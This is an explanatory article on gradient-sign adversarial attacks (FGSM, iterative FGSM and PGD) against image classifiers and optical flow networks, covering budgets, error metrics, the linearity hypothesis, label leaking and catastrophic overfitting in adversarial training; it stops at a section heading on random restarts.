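# Gradient-sign adversarial attacks, from image classifiers to optical flow

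## Adversarial perturbations and what an optical flow network computes

A gradient-sign attack makes a neural network's output wrong by changing every pixel of the input image by a small, fixed amount. For each pixel value, the attacker computes whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, and moves the value in that direction. The resulting change, called an adversarial perturbation (δ), is often too faint for a person to notice. Researchers devised these attacks for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, and later applied them to networks that estimate optical flow, the apparent motion of each pixel between two frames of a video. Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022) report in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* that the first attack on optical flow came five years after the discovery of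 adversarial samples for classifiers, and that every flow attack published up to 2022 used ideas from classification.

### The loss and its two gradients

A classifier takes an image x, a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each possible label. Its loss L is a number that measures how bad the answer is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. For a picture of a cat, a probability of 0.9 on "cat" gives a loss of −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, while a probability of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.61.

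The loss L depends on the image x and the network's weights θ. Its gradient with respect to either one lists how fast the loss changes as each weight or pixel value increases. Training keeps the images fixed and moves the weights a small step against the gradient ∇θL to reduce the loss. An attack instead uses ∇xL to change the pixel values so that the loss rises, while the weights stay fixed. Backpropagation computes both gradients. One backward pass yields an entry of ∇xL for every colour value of every pixel, and a gradient-sign attack keeps only the sign of each entry.

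### Budgets and threat models

With no limit on δ, an attacker could replace the picture of the cat with a picture of a dog. Attacks therefore have a budget ε, the largest perturbation allowed, measured in a stated norm. The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software divides these by 255 before passing them to a network. This is why budgets are written as fractions such as ε = 8/255, a common L∞ budget for classifiers. This budget lets every colour value change by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 200 can end up anywhere from 192 to 208. A value of 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0, because the result must still be a valid colour.

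L2 and L∞ bounds allow different kinds of change. Suppose one perturbation moves every value by 8/255, while another moves only a quarter of the values, by 16/255. Their L2 norms are equal, but the second has twice the L∞ norm. An L2 bound thus lets an attacker change the most important pixels more by changing others less, whereas an L∞ bound limits each value separately. The L2 norm also grows with the size of the image. Schmalfuss and colleagues correct for this by scaling their bound with the square root of the number of values in both frames, so that a bound of 0.01 means an average distortion of 1% of the colour range.

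A threat model states what the attacker knows and may do. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack the weights are out of reach, and the attacker must work from the network's outputs or reuse a perturbation computed on some other network. An untargeted attack only pushes the output away from the right answer, while a targeted attack pushes it towards a result that the attacker has chosen. Schmalfuss and colleagues trace the earliest formulation of a targeted attack to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who posed it as an optimisation problem:

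minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here C is the classifier's label, t the chosen wrong label, and m the number of pixel values. The attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier output t. Gradient-sign attacks instead fix the size of the perturbation and raise the error as much as possible within that limit. They are also global attacks, which can change any pixel, unlike patch attacks, which confine a conspicuous change to one small region.

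### From one label to a field of vectors

A classifier's probabilities shift smoothly as the image changes, but its label changes only when another class becomes the most probable, so an untargeted attack either succeeds or fails. In semantic segmentation, which labels each pixel as road, car, sky and so on, the same is true of each pixel. An attack can change some labels and leave others, so its overall success depends on how many it changes.

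Optical flow has no class boundaries, because its output is continuous. *Foundation Model Driven Optical Flow* (Chanda and Kumar, 2026) represents the flow between two frames of height H and width W as an H × W × 2 array, with a horizontal component u and a vertical component v for every pixel. A pixel at column 100 and row 50 with a flow of (6, 8) moves to column 106 and row 58. For a frame of 1024 by 436 pixels, the network outputs almost 900,000 real numbers. Segmentation is also a dense prediction task, meaning that it gives an output for every pixel, but each output is a label that is either right or wrong, whereas a flow vector can be wrong by any amount.

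Classical optical flow methods assume brightness constancy, meaning that a point keeps the same intensity as it moves from one frame to the next. In *Learning to Estimate Hidden Motions with Global Motion Aggregation*, Jiang, Campbell and colleagues (2021) stress that this assumption fails when a point passes behind an object or leaves the picture. Such a point has no match in the second frame, so its motion has to be inferred from other pixels. The flow at one pixel can therefore depend on image content far from it.

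### Measuring the error

The end-point error (EPE) is the distance in pixels between two flow vectors:

EPE = √((u − u′)² + (v − v′)²)

The average end-point error (AEE) is the mean of this distance over the image. Many papers, including most that report benchmark results, also call the average EPE. *FlowNet* (Fischer, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2015) used it as a training loss for the first convolutional flow networks. *PWC-Net* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2017) writes its version as L(Θ), a function of the learnable parameters alone, since the frames are fixed during training. An attacker can take a similar distance between flow fields and differentiate it with respect to the two frames, each of which can receive its own perturbation.

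KITTI 2015, a benchmark of driving scenes, also reports a percentage of outliers, F1-all. (KITTI's own tables spell it Fl, with a letter l, for flow.) According to KITTI's *Scene Flow Evaluation 2015*, a pixel counts as correct if its end-point error is below 3 pixels or below 5% of the true motion. An outlier has to fail both tests. Four invented pixels show how the measures differ:

| Pixel | True flow | Predicted flow | EPE | Share of true motion | Outlier |
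|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | (10, 1) | 1 | 10% | no |
| B | (6, 8) | (9, 12) | 5 | 50% | yes |
| C | (100, 0) | (96, 0) | 4 | 4% | no |
| D | (3, 4) | (3, 6) | 2 | 40% | no |

The AEE is 3 pixels and F1-all is 25%. Some papers misstate the outlier rule. Jiang and colleagues, for example, describe an outlier as a vector whose error exceeds 3 pixels or 5%, which would make all four pixels outliers.

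If an attack changes the prediction at pixel B to (36, 48), the error there grows from 5 pixels to 50 and the AEE rises from 3 to 14.25. F1-all stays at 25% because B was already an outlier. F1-all behaves somewhat like a classifier's accuracy because it applies a threshold at each pixel. The AEE has no threshold, so a few very large errors can dominate it.

KITTI 2015 has 200 training scenes and 200 test scenes. Its true flow comes from a laser scanner, with human annotation for moving objects, and covers only part of each image. The other standard dataset, MPI Sintel, comes from an open-source animated film, so its flow is known exactly at every pixel. It contains 1,064 frames of 1024 by 436 pixels, which make 1,041 training pairs. The clean version has shading and reflections, and the final version adds motion blur, defocus and atmospheric effects such as fog. The dataset's makers want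 it to encourage research on problems including long-range motion and motion blur (*About MPI-Sintel Flow*, Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems). In *A Naturalistic Open Source Movie for Optical Flow Evaluation*, Butler, Wulff and colleagues (2012) compared the film's image and motion statistics with those of similar clips from real films and judged it a reasonable proxy for real video. The survey of published models in *FlyingDrones* (2026) confirms that Sintel and KITTI remain the usual datasets for final training.

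### Flow networks and the correlation layer

An optical flow network has to compare two frames to find where each pixel moved. Fischer and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. FlowNetS stacks the frames into a single input and passes them through ordinary convolutional layers, with no layer dedicated to matching. FlowNetC processes each frame separately before joining the results in a correlation layer.

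By that point each frame has become a feature map, a coarse grid in which every position holds a vector describing the local appearance. The correlation layer takes the vector f₁(x₁) at a position in the first map and computes its inner product with vectors f₂(x₂) at nearby positions in the second:

c(x₁, x₂) = ⟨f₁(x₁), f₂(x₂)⟩

A large value means the two places look alike. If the first frame has the vector (1, 0) at some position, and the second has (0.9, 0.1) three steps to the right and (0, 1) everywhere else, the dot products are 0.9 at that one offset and 0 at the others, which suggests a motion of three steps to the right. The general form of the layer sums such products over small patches, but FlowNetC uses single positions. It searches up to 20 steps in each direction and tests every second offset, giving 441 values per position. The full set of values is called the cost volume.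 The layer, which attackers can also exploit, has no trainable weights; the layers after it learn to turn these values into flow.

SpyNet, introduced in *Optical Flow Estimation using a Spatial Pyramid Network* (Ranjan and Black, 2016), estimates flow without a correlation layer. It starts from heavily shrunken copies of the frames, on which even large motions span only a few pixels. At each finer scale, it warps the second frame by the flow found so far, and a small network of five convolutional layers estimates the correction.

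PWC-Net also works from coarse to fine, but it warps learned features instead of the images. At every scale, it then builds a cost volume with a search range of only 4 pixels, since warping has already removed most of the motion.

RAFT (Teed and Deng, 2020) drops the restriction to nearby positions. It compares every position in one frame with every position in the other at one eighth of the image resolution, which takes nearly 50 million inner products for a Sintel pair. A recurrent unit, which applies the same weights at each step, starts from zero flow and repeatedly looks up the correlation values around its current estimate to update it.

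GMA is RAFT with an attention module, which lets each pixel use motion features from other pixels of similar appearance in the first frame. The module mainly helps with hidden points. Most measurements of attacks on optical flow come from these designs and FlowNet2, a larger network that stacks several FlowNets.

The most accurate networks of 2026 look different. They are transformers, networks built mainly from attention layers, and several of them have no explicit correlation layer. Bargatin, Yakovenko and colleagues (2026), in *FreeFlow*, removed the cost volume, the warping and the repeated updates, and took first place on both versions of Sintel. Their comparison of benchmark results shows how far accuracy has moved:

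| Network | KITTI 2015 (F1-all) | Sintel clean (AEE) | Sintel final (AEE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 10.41% | 4.16 | 5.74 |
| PWC-Net | 9.60% | 3.90 | 5.04 |
| RAFT | 5.10% | 1.61 | 2.86 |
| GMA | 5.15% | 1.39 | 2.47 |
| FreeFlow, largest version | 3.23% | 0.68 | 1.48 |

On KITTI, some methods that use three or more frames do better, with the best at 2.85%. Another transformer, *FlowIt* (2026), leads its own comparison group on Sintel. In *FAST*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned a transformer pretrained on single images into a flow network by rerouting some of its attention layers so that each frame attends to the other. They point out that attention between two frames computes inner products between all pairs of positions, which is what RAFT's correlation volume contains. A network without a correlation layer may therefore still match features in much the same way, though this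 does not settle whether it has the same weaknesses.

Accuracy on clean frames and stability under attack are separate properties, and stability is harder to define for flow than for classification. For a classifier, a stronger attack needs a smaller perturbation to change the label. Schmalfuss and colleagues argue that this definition does not carry over to flow, because a small perturbation is unlikely to produce an arbitrarily large change in a flow field, and it is unclear whether a given network can output a given field. They propose limiting the size of the perturbation and measuring how much damage an attack does within that limit. Gradient-sign attacks already work within a fixed limit, but their inventors designed them for classifiers, where raising the loss far enough eventually changes the label. Flow has no label to change, so what these attacks do to a flow network is a separate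 question.

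## The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest gradient-sign attack. It computes the gradient once and takes a single step of the full size ε. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method and proposed a hypothesis about why small changes to an input can fool a neural network.

### Deriving the step

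Let g = ∇xL be the gradient at the clean image. Close to that image, the loss is roughly linear in the perturbation:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ = L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Because an L∞ budget limits each δᵢ separately, to the range from −ε to ε, the attacker can maximise each term of the sum on its own. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε, which makes it ε|gᵢ|. Over the whole image this gives

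δ = ε · sign(g), with a gain in loss of ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values. A pixel with a tiny gradient entry moves as far as one with a large entry, because under this norm the extra movement uses up no budget. A final clipping step keeps the colours valid.

Under an L2 budget, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g · δ is largest when δ points in the same direction as g:

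δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, with a gain of ε‖g‖₂

If the loss gradient at two pixels is (3, −1), a sign step with ε = 0.1 is (0.1, −0.1) and raises the loss by 0.4 to first order. An L2 step of the same length, 0.141, is about (0.134, −0.045) and raises it by 0.447. The L2 step does better by changing the first pixel more, but that change exceeds the L∞ limit of 0.1.

The targeted version has a minus sign. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, write it as

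δ = −ε · sign(∇xL(x, t))

where L(x, t) is the loss computed as if the chosen wrong label t were correct. Reducing this loss makes t more probable. They took t to be either a random label or the one that the network considered least likely for the clean image.

### A linear score with 150,528 inputs

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a classifier computes a score s = w · x in which every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. The gradient of this score is w at every image, so the linear approximation is exact. With ε = 1/255, a single step of an ordinary image file, the sign perturbation raises the score by

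(1/255) × 150,528 × 0.001 ≈ 0.59

If a coin toss decides the sign of each change instead, most of the contributions cancel. The average effect is zero, with a standard deviation of

(1/255) × 0.001 × √150,528 ≈ 0.0015

The adversarial perturbation and the random noise are equally large at every pixel, but the adversarial perturbation has about 388 times the effect, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs. A network can therefore be almost unaffected by random noise and still fail under an equally faint adversarial perturbation.

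The example also shows why the numerical values of budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 1/255 can raise this score by at most 0.0015, because the sign perturbation has an L2 norm of about 1.52.

### The linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave too linearly, not because they are highly nonlinear, as Szegedy and colleagues had suggested. If the weights of a linear score have an average size m, a sign perturbation that changes each pixel by ε changes the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs n even if ε stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues also pointed out that many deep networks are built from almost linear parts because these make the networks easier to train. A rectified linear unit, for instance, returns its input if that is positive and zero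 otherwise.

If the hypothesis is right, an attack derived from a linear approximation should also work on deep networks. In the paper's best-known demonstration, GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, labelled a picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a sign step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

The tests on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, used a much larger ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes of this size are visible, but "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" justifies them on the grounds that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank and people can still read the digits easily. A softmax classifier, which turns linear scores into probabilities, misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed digits. A maxout network, whose units each return the largest of several linear functions, misclassified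 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour pictures in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, FGSM finds exactly the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y(w · x + b) is the margin by which the answer is correct, so the loss rises as m falls. The FGSM perturbation, −εy · sign(w), lowers m by ε‖w‖₁, the most that any perturbation within the budget can. A logistic regression model that separated 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under this attack at ε = 0.25.

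The hypothesis may also explain why a perturbation computed on one network often fools another. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports wrong labels over a wide, continuous range of ε along the sign direction, not in isolated pockets. A second network therefore needs only a roughly similar gradient to fail as well. When a maxout network and a softmax classifier both misclassified an image made for the maxout network, they agreed on the wrong label 84.6% of the time.

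Because FGSM needs little computation, it also made adversarial training practical. In adversarial training, a network trains on perturbed images with their correct labels. At each step, Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the loss on the clean images and the loss on FGSM versions computed from the network's current weights. The maxout network's error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. With a larger network, the error rate on clean digits also fell, from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. Training on random changes of ±ε barely helped, leaving an error rate of 86.2% on FGSM images. This agrees with the linear example, where random signs mostly cancel.

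These successes show that one linear step is often enough to fool a network. They do not establish that linearity is the cause.

### The main objection and later explanations

Tanay and Griffin (*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, 2016) object that the score also grows with the number of inputs. If the weights and pixels keep the same distributions, both w · x and the change εmn grow in proportion to n, so their ratio stays constant. To test this, they enlarged MNIST images from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. To make the classifier fail on 99% of the digits, the perturbation needed an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Divided by the side length of the image, both norms are about 0.16 per pixel, so having fifty times as many inputs did not make the classifier noticeably easier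 to fool.

They also built a linear problem without adversarial examples. Each image was noise on the left and either plain black or plain white on the right. The trained classifier did not use the left half, so the only way to change its output was to turn the right half grey and then the opposite colour, which a person would also see as a change of class. Their own explanation for adversarial examples is that the boundary between two classes can tilt until it passes close to the images. The tilt is along directions in which the training images hardly vary, so it barely reduces accuracy.

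The disagreement depends on whether the perturbation lines up with the weights much better than the image does. When it does, high dimension matters. In the worked example, if all 150,528 weights are +0.001, the score measures brightness, so a mid-grey image scores about 75 and a change of 0.59 is trivial. If the signs of the weights have no relation to the image, positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and a typical score is only about 0.22 for pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The same change of 0.59 is enough to reverse the sign of most of these scores.

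Networks with random weights are one such case. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that, for an input x with d values, a single step of length roughly ‖x‖/√d along the gradient changes the sign of the output with high probability. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to a wider class of networks. Both results support the linear view, but only for untrained networks, and training could produce either kind of weights.

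Researchers still don't agree on why adversarial examples exist. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition is a major cause, perhaps the main one. Superposition means a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and interfere. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and changing robustness changed superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they showed only the second effect.

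Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look instead at the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with high confidence. For a standard ImageNet classifier with 150,528 inputs, they estimate that this set has more than 130,000 dimensions, while natural pictures of a class vary in only about 20. A set with so many dimensions will lie close to almost any image. Across 18 networks, lower-dimensional sets correlated with greater robustness, but the causal argument rests on a simplified geometric model.

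*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) still applies the linear view, using the drop in accuracy under FGSM to measure how linear a network is. This measure is rough because the gain ε‖g‖₁ also depends on the size of the gradient, so a perfectly linear function with small weights would lose little accuracy.

### Curvature

If the loss were linear throughout the budget, one step would find the worst perturbation and more steps could not improve on it. Multi-step attacks are in fact stronger, and Salvatore and colleagues take this as evidence that linearity is not a full explanation. Kurakin and colleagues measured the gap on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. FGSM produced error rates of about 63% to 69% for budgets between 2/255 and 32/255, whereas repeated small steps towards the least likely label could raise the error rate above 99%.

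The failure comes from the next term in the approximation of the loss:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The matrix H holds the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes with the image. Suppose changing a single pixel value by δ changes the loss by δ − 10δ². The gradient at the clean image is 1, so FGSM raises the pixel value. A step of 0.05 increases the loss by 0.025, but a step of 0.2 in the same direction overshoots the peak and leaves the loss 0.2 lower than at the clean image.

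Measurements on ImageNet are consistent with overshooting. Under a single step towards the least likely label, the accuracy of a normally trained Inception v3 fell from 78.4% to 30.8% at ε = 2/255 and to 27.2% at 4/255. It was still 27.2% at 8/255 and rose to 29.5% at 16/255. A larger ε allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so an attack that always found the worst perturbation would never weaken as ε grew.

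*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) measures this effect with gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it. A value of 1 means the gradient's direction does not change, so FGSM is optimal. A value near 0 means the gradient at the clean image contains almost no information about the best direction elsewhere in the budget.

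### Label leaking

Adversarial training exposes another weakness of the single step. When Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on FGSM images, it classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. They compared it with a network trained and tested on single steps towards the least likely label:

| Attack used for training and testing | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
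|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely label | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about that label. This is called label leaking. The simplest case is logistic regression, where the perturbation is −ε · sign(w) for one class and +ε · sign(w) for the other, so recognising the pattern is enough to identify the class. In a deep network the pattern also varies with the image, but single-step perturbations are apparently regular enough for the network to learn the pattern during training.

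The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label, and also when it took many steps, presumably because the resulting patterns are less predictable. For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommend computing the step from the network's predicted label. They also found leaking in the MNIST network from the original FGSM paper, in 79 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, which had been hidden by the many errors that the attack caused.

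### Catastrophic overfitting

Even without label leaking, training on single-step attacks gave Inception v3 little protection against multi-step ones. After training on single steps towards the least likely label, it classified about 74% of images correctly under the same attack at ε = 16/255, but only 1.5% when the attacker repeated the step. Training on multi-step attacks works better but is slow, because each additional attack step adds a backward pass per batch.

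Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that FGSM training could work after all, and named its characteristic failure catastrophic overfitting. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at ε = 8/255 and tested them with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small sign steps from a random start and stays within the budget. Ordinary FGSM training gave 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. Starting each FGSM step from a random point within the budget raised the PGD accuracy to 44.01%, and a slightly longer step of 10/255 raised it to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 reduced it to zero. Training on seven-step PGD reached 50.69% but took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for FGSM training.

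Random starts help mainly by making the average perturbation smaller, which keeps it in the region where the linear approximation holds. Wong and colleagues had attributed the improvement to variety, because random starts produce changes of every size up to ε and not only ±ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting multi-step training examples to changes of ±ε. Accuracy under PGD was 50.64% with the restriction and 50.48% without it, so variety was not the reason. When they stopped both kinds of training early, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 did about as well (45.35%) as FGSM with random starts (45.60%). At ε = 10/255, random starts no longer prevented the collapse.

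In one of their training runs, accuracy under PGD dropped abruptly from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. The network had become strongly curved around each image, and the FGSM step no longer pointed towards the perturbations that would fool it.

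The same thing happened in a network with a single convolutional layer and only four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified fine noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the collapse could not be traced to individual filters. Adding a penalty for low gradient alignment prevented the collapse in tests on CIFAR-10 but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training.

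Researchers have since found many other remedies. *SORA* (2026) groups several into those that add randomness and those that adapt the step size. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) also covers better starting perturbations, regularisation, and a method that removes label information during training. It is less clear how far these remedies explain the collapse.

An early sign of the collapse, according to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), is that the FGSM step lowers the loss on a few training images, as in the one-pixel example of overshooting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely loses features shared between classes. Neither paper establishes what causes the collapse.

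In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern planted in training images that later triggers a particular label. They argue that FGSM perturbations contain a weak trigger for the correct class, and that the network learns to rely on it. The evidence for this account, which resembles label leaking, is mixed. On training images, a collapsed network was at least as accurate with the perturbation as without it, which fits a helpful trigger. In the paper's final evaluation, however, one such network scored 80.80% on clean images, 76.62% under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD. The FGSM perturbation slightly lowered accuracy there, whereas it had raised accuracy in Kurakin and colleagues' experiment.

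*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of the event. Pan saved a CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches, along with a running average of its recent weights. Within one 100-batch interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept their robustness. Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along this path, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Reversing the change would therefore barely affect the loss that training minimizes.

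This explains why a collapsed network does not recover better than it explains why the weights drift there. Pan treats the drift as random in the theoretical argument but finds a persistent bias in plain FGSM training, where resetting the weights to their average does not work. The reset does work with a modified training method that keeps the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images close together. Half of that method's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none collapsed with them.

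The collapse ends in gradient masking, in which the gradients become useless to an attacker although the network is still vulnerable. An attack with a few extra steps may not reveal this. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% during the collapse, while the ten-step attack was defeating the network.

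## Multi-step versions of the attack

A multi-step attack takes many small sign steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. This lets it follow the curvature of the loss, which can make a single FGSM step overshoot. Each step requires one backward pass, so a 20-step attack takes about 20 times as much computation as FGSM.

### The loop line by line

Let x be the clean image, with colour values from 0 to 1, and let x(t) be the image after t steps. Each pass through the loop has five lines:

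1. Run the network on x(t) and backpropagate the loss to obtain the gradient ∇xL(x(t), y), where y is the correct label.
2. Replace every entry of the gradient with its sign: +1, −1 or 0.
3. Add α times the sign to each colour value. The number α is the step size.
4. Return any value that now differs from its clean value by more than ε to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection onto the ε-box, the set of all images within L∞ distance ε of x.
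5. Raise values below 0 to 0 and lower values above 1 to 1.

In one formula:

x(t+1) = Clip[0, 1] { Clip[x − ε, x + ε] { x(t) + α · sign(∇xL(x(t), y)) } }

The projection keeps each pixel value within ε of its value in the clean image, so small steps can't add up to a larger change. Suppose a red value is 250 on a scale from 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2. If the gradient entry stays positive, the value goes to 252 and 254 and then stops at 255, although ε alone would allow 258. If the entry then turns negative, the value falls by 2 at each step and can go down to 242.

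Lines 4 and 5 treat each value separately and could be swapped. Under an L2 budget, the step is the gradient scaled to length α, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer. A targeted attack subtracts the step, as in targeted FGSM.

### I-FGSM and PGD

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this loop as the "basic iterative method", now often called I-FGSM. The method starts at the clean image. They set α to 1 on the scale from 0 to 255 and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16.

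When tested against Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, I-FGSM caused more wrong labels than FGSM at budgets below 48/255 but did not improve further at larger budgets. FGSM brought accuracy close to zero at 128/255, a budget at which people can no longer recognise the images either.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the loop at a random point in the ε-box. They also ran it several times from different points and counted an image as robust only if every run failed. They called the attack projected gradient descent (PGD), after a standard optimisation method. The word "descent" fits because raising L is the same as lowering −L.

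Papers use the names "basic iterative method" and "PGD" inconsistently. *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) credits PGD to Kurakin and colleagues, although its own version begins with random noise. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses "PGD-attack" whether the attack starts from the original image or a random point. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the basic iterative method as essentially iterative FGSM, also called PGD. A result labelled "PGD" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper reports the starting point, step size, number of steps and number of restarts.

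### A worked example

The starting point can decide whether the attack works. Suppose that changing two pixel values by a and b changes the loss by

L(a, b) = a + b − 40ab, with |a| ≤ 0.1 and |b| ≤ 0.1

The gradient is (1 − 40b, 1 − 40a). At the clean image, (0, 0), it is (1, 1), so FGSM raises both values by the full budget and lands on (0.1, 0.1). The loss there is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, lower than at the clean image.

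I-FGSM with α = 0.025 first moves to (0.025, 0.025), where L = 0.025 and both gradient entries are zero, so it stops. This point is a saddle, where the loss falls if a and b move in the same direction but rises if they move in opposite directions. A different step size would not help. The two gradient entries are equal whenever a = b, so an attack that starts at (0, 0) never leaves this diagonal, where the highest loss is 0.025.

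The same steps from a random start at (0.02, −0.02) take another path:

| Step | (a, b) | Gradient | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.020, −0.020) | (1.8, 0.2) | 0.016 |
| 1 | (0.045, 0.005) | (0.8, −0.8) | 0.041 |
| 2 | (0.070, −0.020) | (1.8, −1.8) | 0.106 |
| 3 | (0.095, −0.045) | (2.8, −2.8) | 0.221 |
| 4 | (0.100, −0.070) | (3.8, −3.0) | 0.310 |
| 5 | (0.100, −0.095) | (4.8, −3.0) | 0.385 |
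| 6 | (0.100, −0.100) | (5.0, −3.0) | 0.400 |

From the fourth step on, the projection holds *a* at 0.1. The final loss of 0.4 is the maximum in the box, and the opposite corner, (−0.1, 0.1), gives the same loss.

Not every random start works. From (0.01, 0.005), a step of α = 0.025 leads to (0.035, 0.03), where both gradient entries are negative, so the next step leads back to the start. The attack alternates between these two points forever, with a loss no higher than 0.023. With α = 0.004, the fourth step from the same start reaches (0.026, 0.021), where the gradient entries have opposite signs, and the attack arrives at (0.1, −0.1) after 35 steps in total.

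### Step size, budget and number of steps

After N steps of size α, no pixel value has moved more than Nα from its starting point. With α = 0.002 and ε = 0.02, an attack that starts at the clean image needs at least ten steps to reach the bound. If it takes only five, no value can change by more than 0.01, so a result reported for ε = 0.02 is actually for an attack with ε = 0.01.

With a step size α of ε/10, ten steps move a value by the full ε only if its gradient keeps the same sign. If one of the ten steps goes the other way, the value ends at 0.8ε, and crossing from one side of the box to the other takes 20 steps. Attackers therefore usually take more than ε/α steps. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, enough for a total movement of 14/255. For MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3.

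Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few iterations unless the step size α is extremely small, and that such small steps don't lead to better final results. The number of iterations is therefore a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

### Why the attack keeps only the sign

The sign step discards the sizes of the gradient entries, so even an entry barely larger than rounding error changes the corresponding input value by the full α. The steps also stay the same size near a maximum inside the box, which is why the attack in the example could jump back and forth.

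One reason multi-step attacks keep the sign of the gradient is that, under an L∞ budget, each sign step changes the loss the most to first order, as in FGSM.

Mądry and colleagues give a more practical reason, which is that the sign makes it simpler to choose the step size. The length of the raw gradient can vary enormously during an attack. For a classifier with two labels and scores z₁ (correct) and z₂, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

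∇xL = −(1 − p) · ∇x(z₁ − z₂)

where p is the probability on the correct label. At the start of an attack p may be 0.9999, which makes the first factor 0.0001. Once p has fallen to 0.1, the factor is 0.9, or 9,000 times as large. A multiplier that suits the raw gradient at the end would barely move the image at the beginning. The sign removes this factor, provided that the computer hasn't rounded it to zero. Dividing the gradient by its L2 norm would remove it too, but those steps suit an L2 budget.

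### Random restarts and the min-max view

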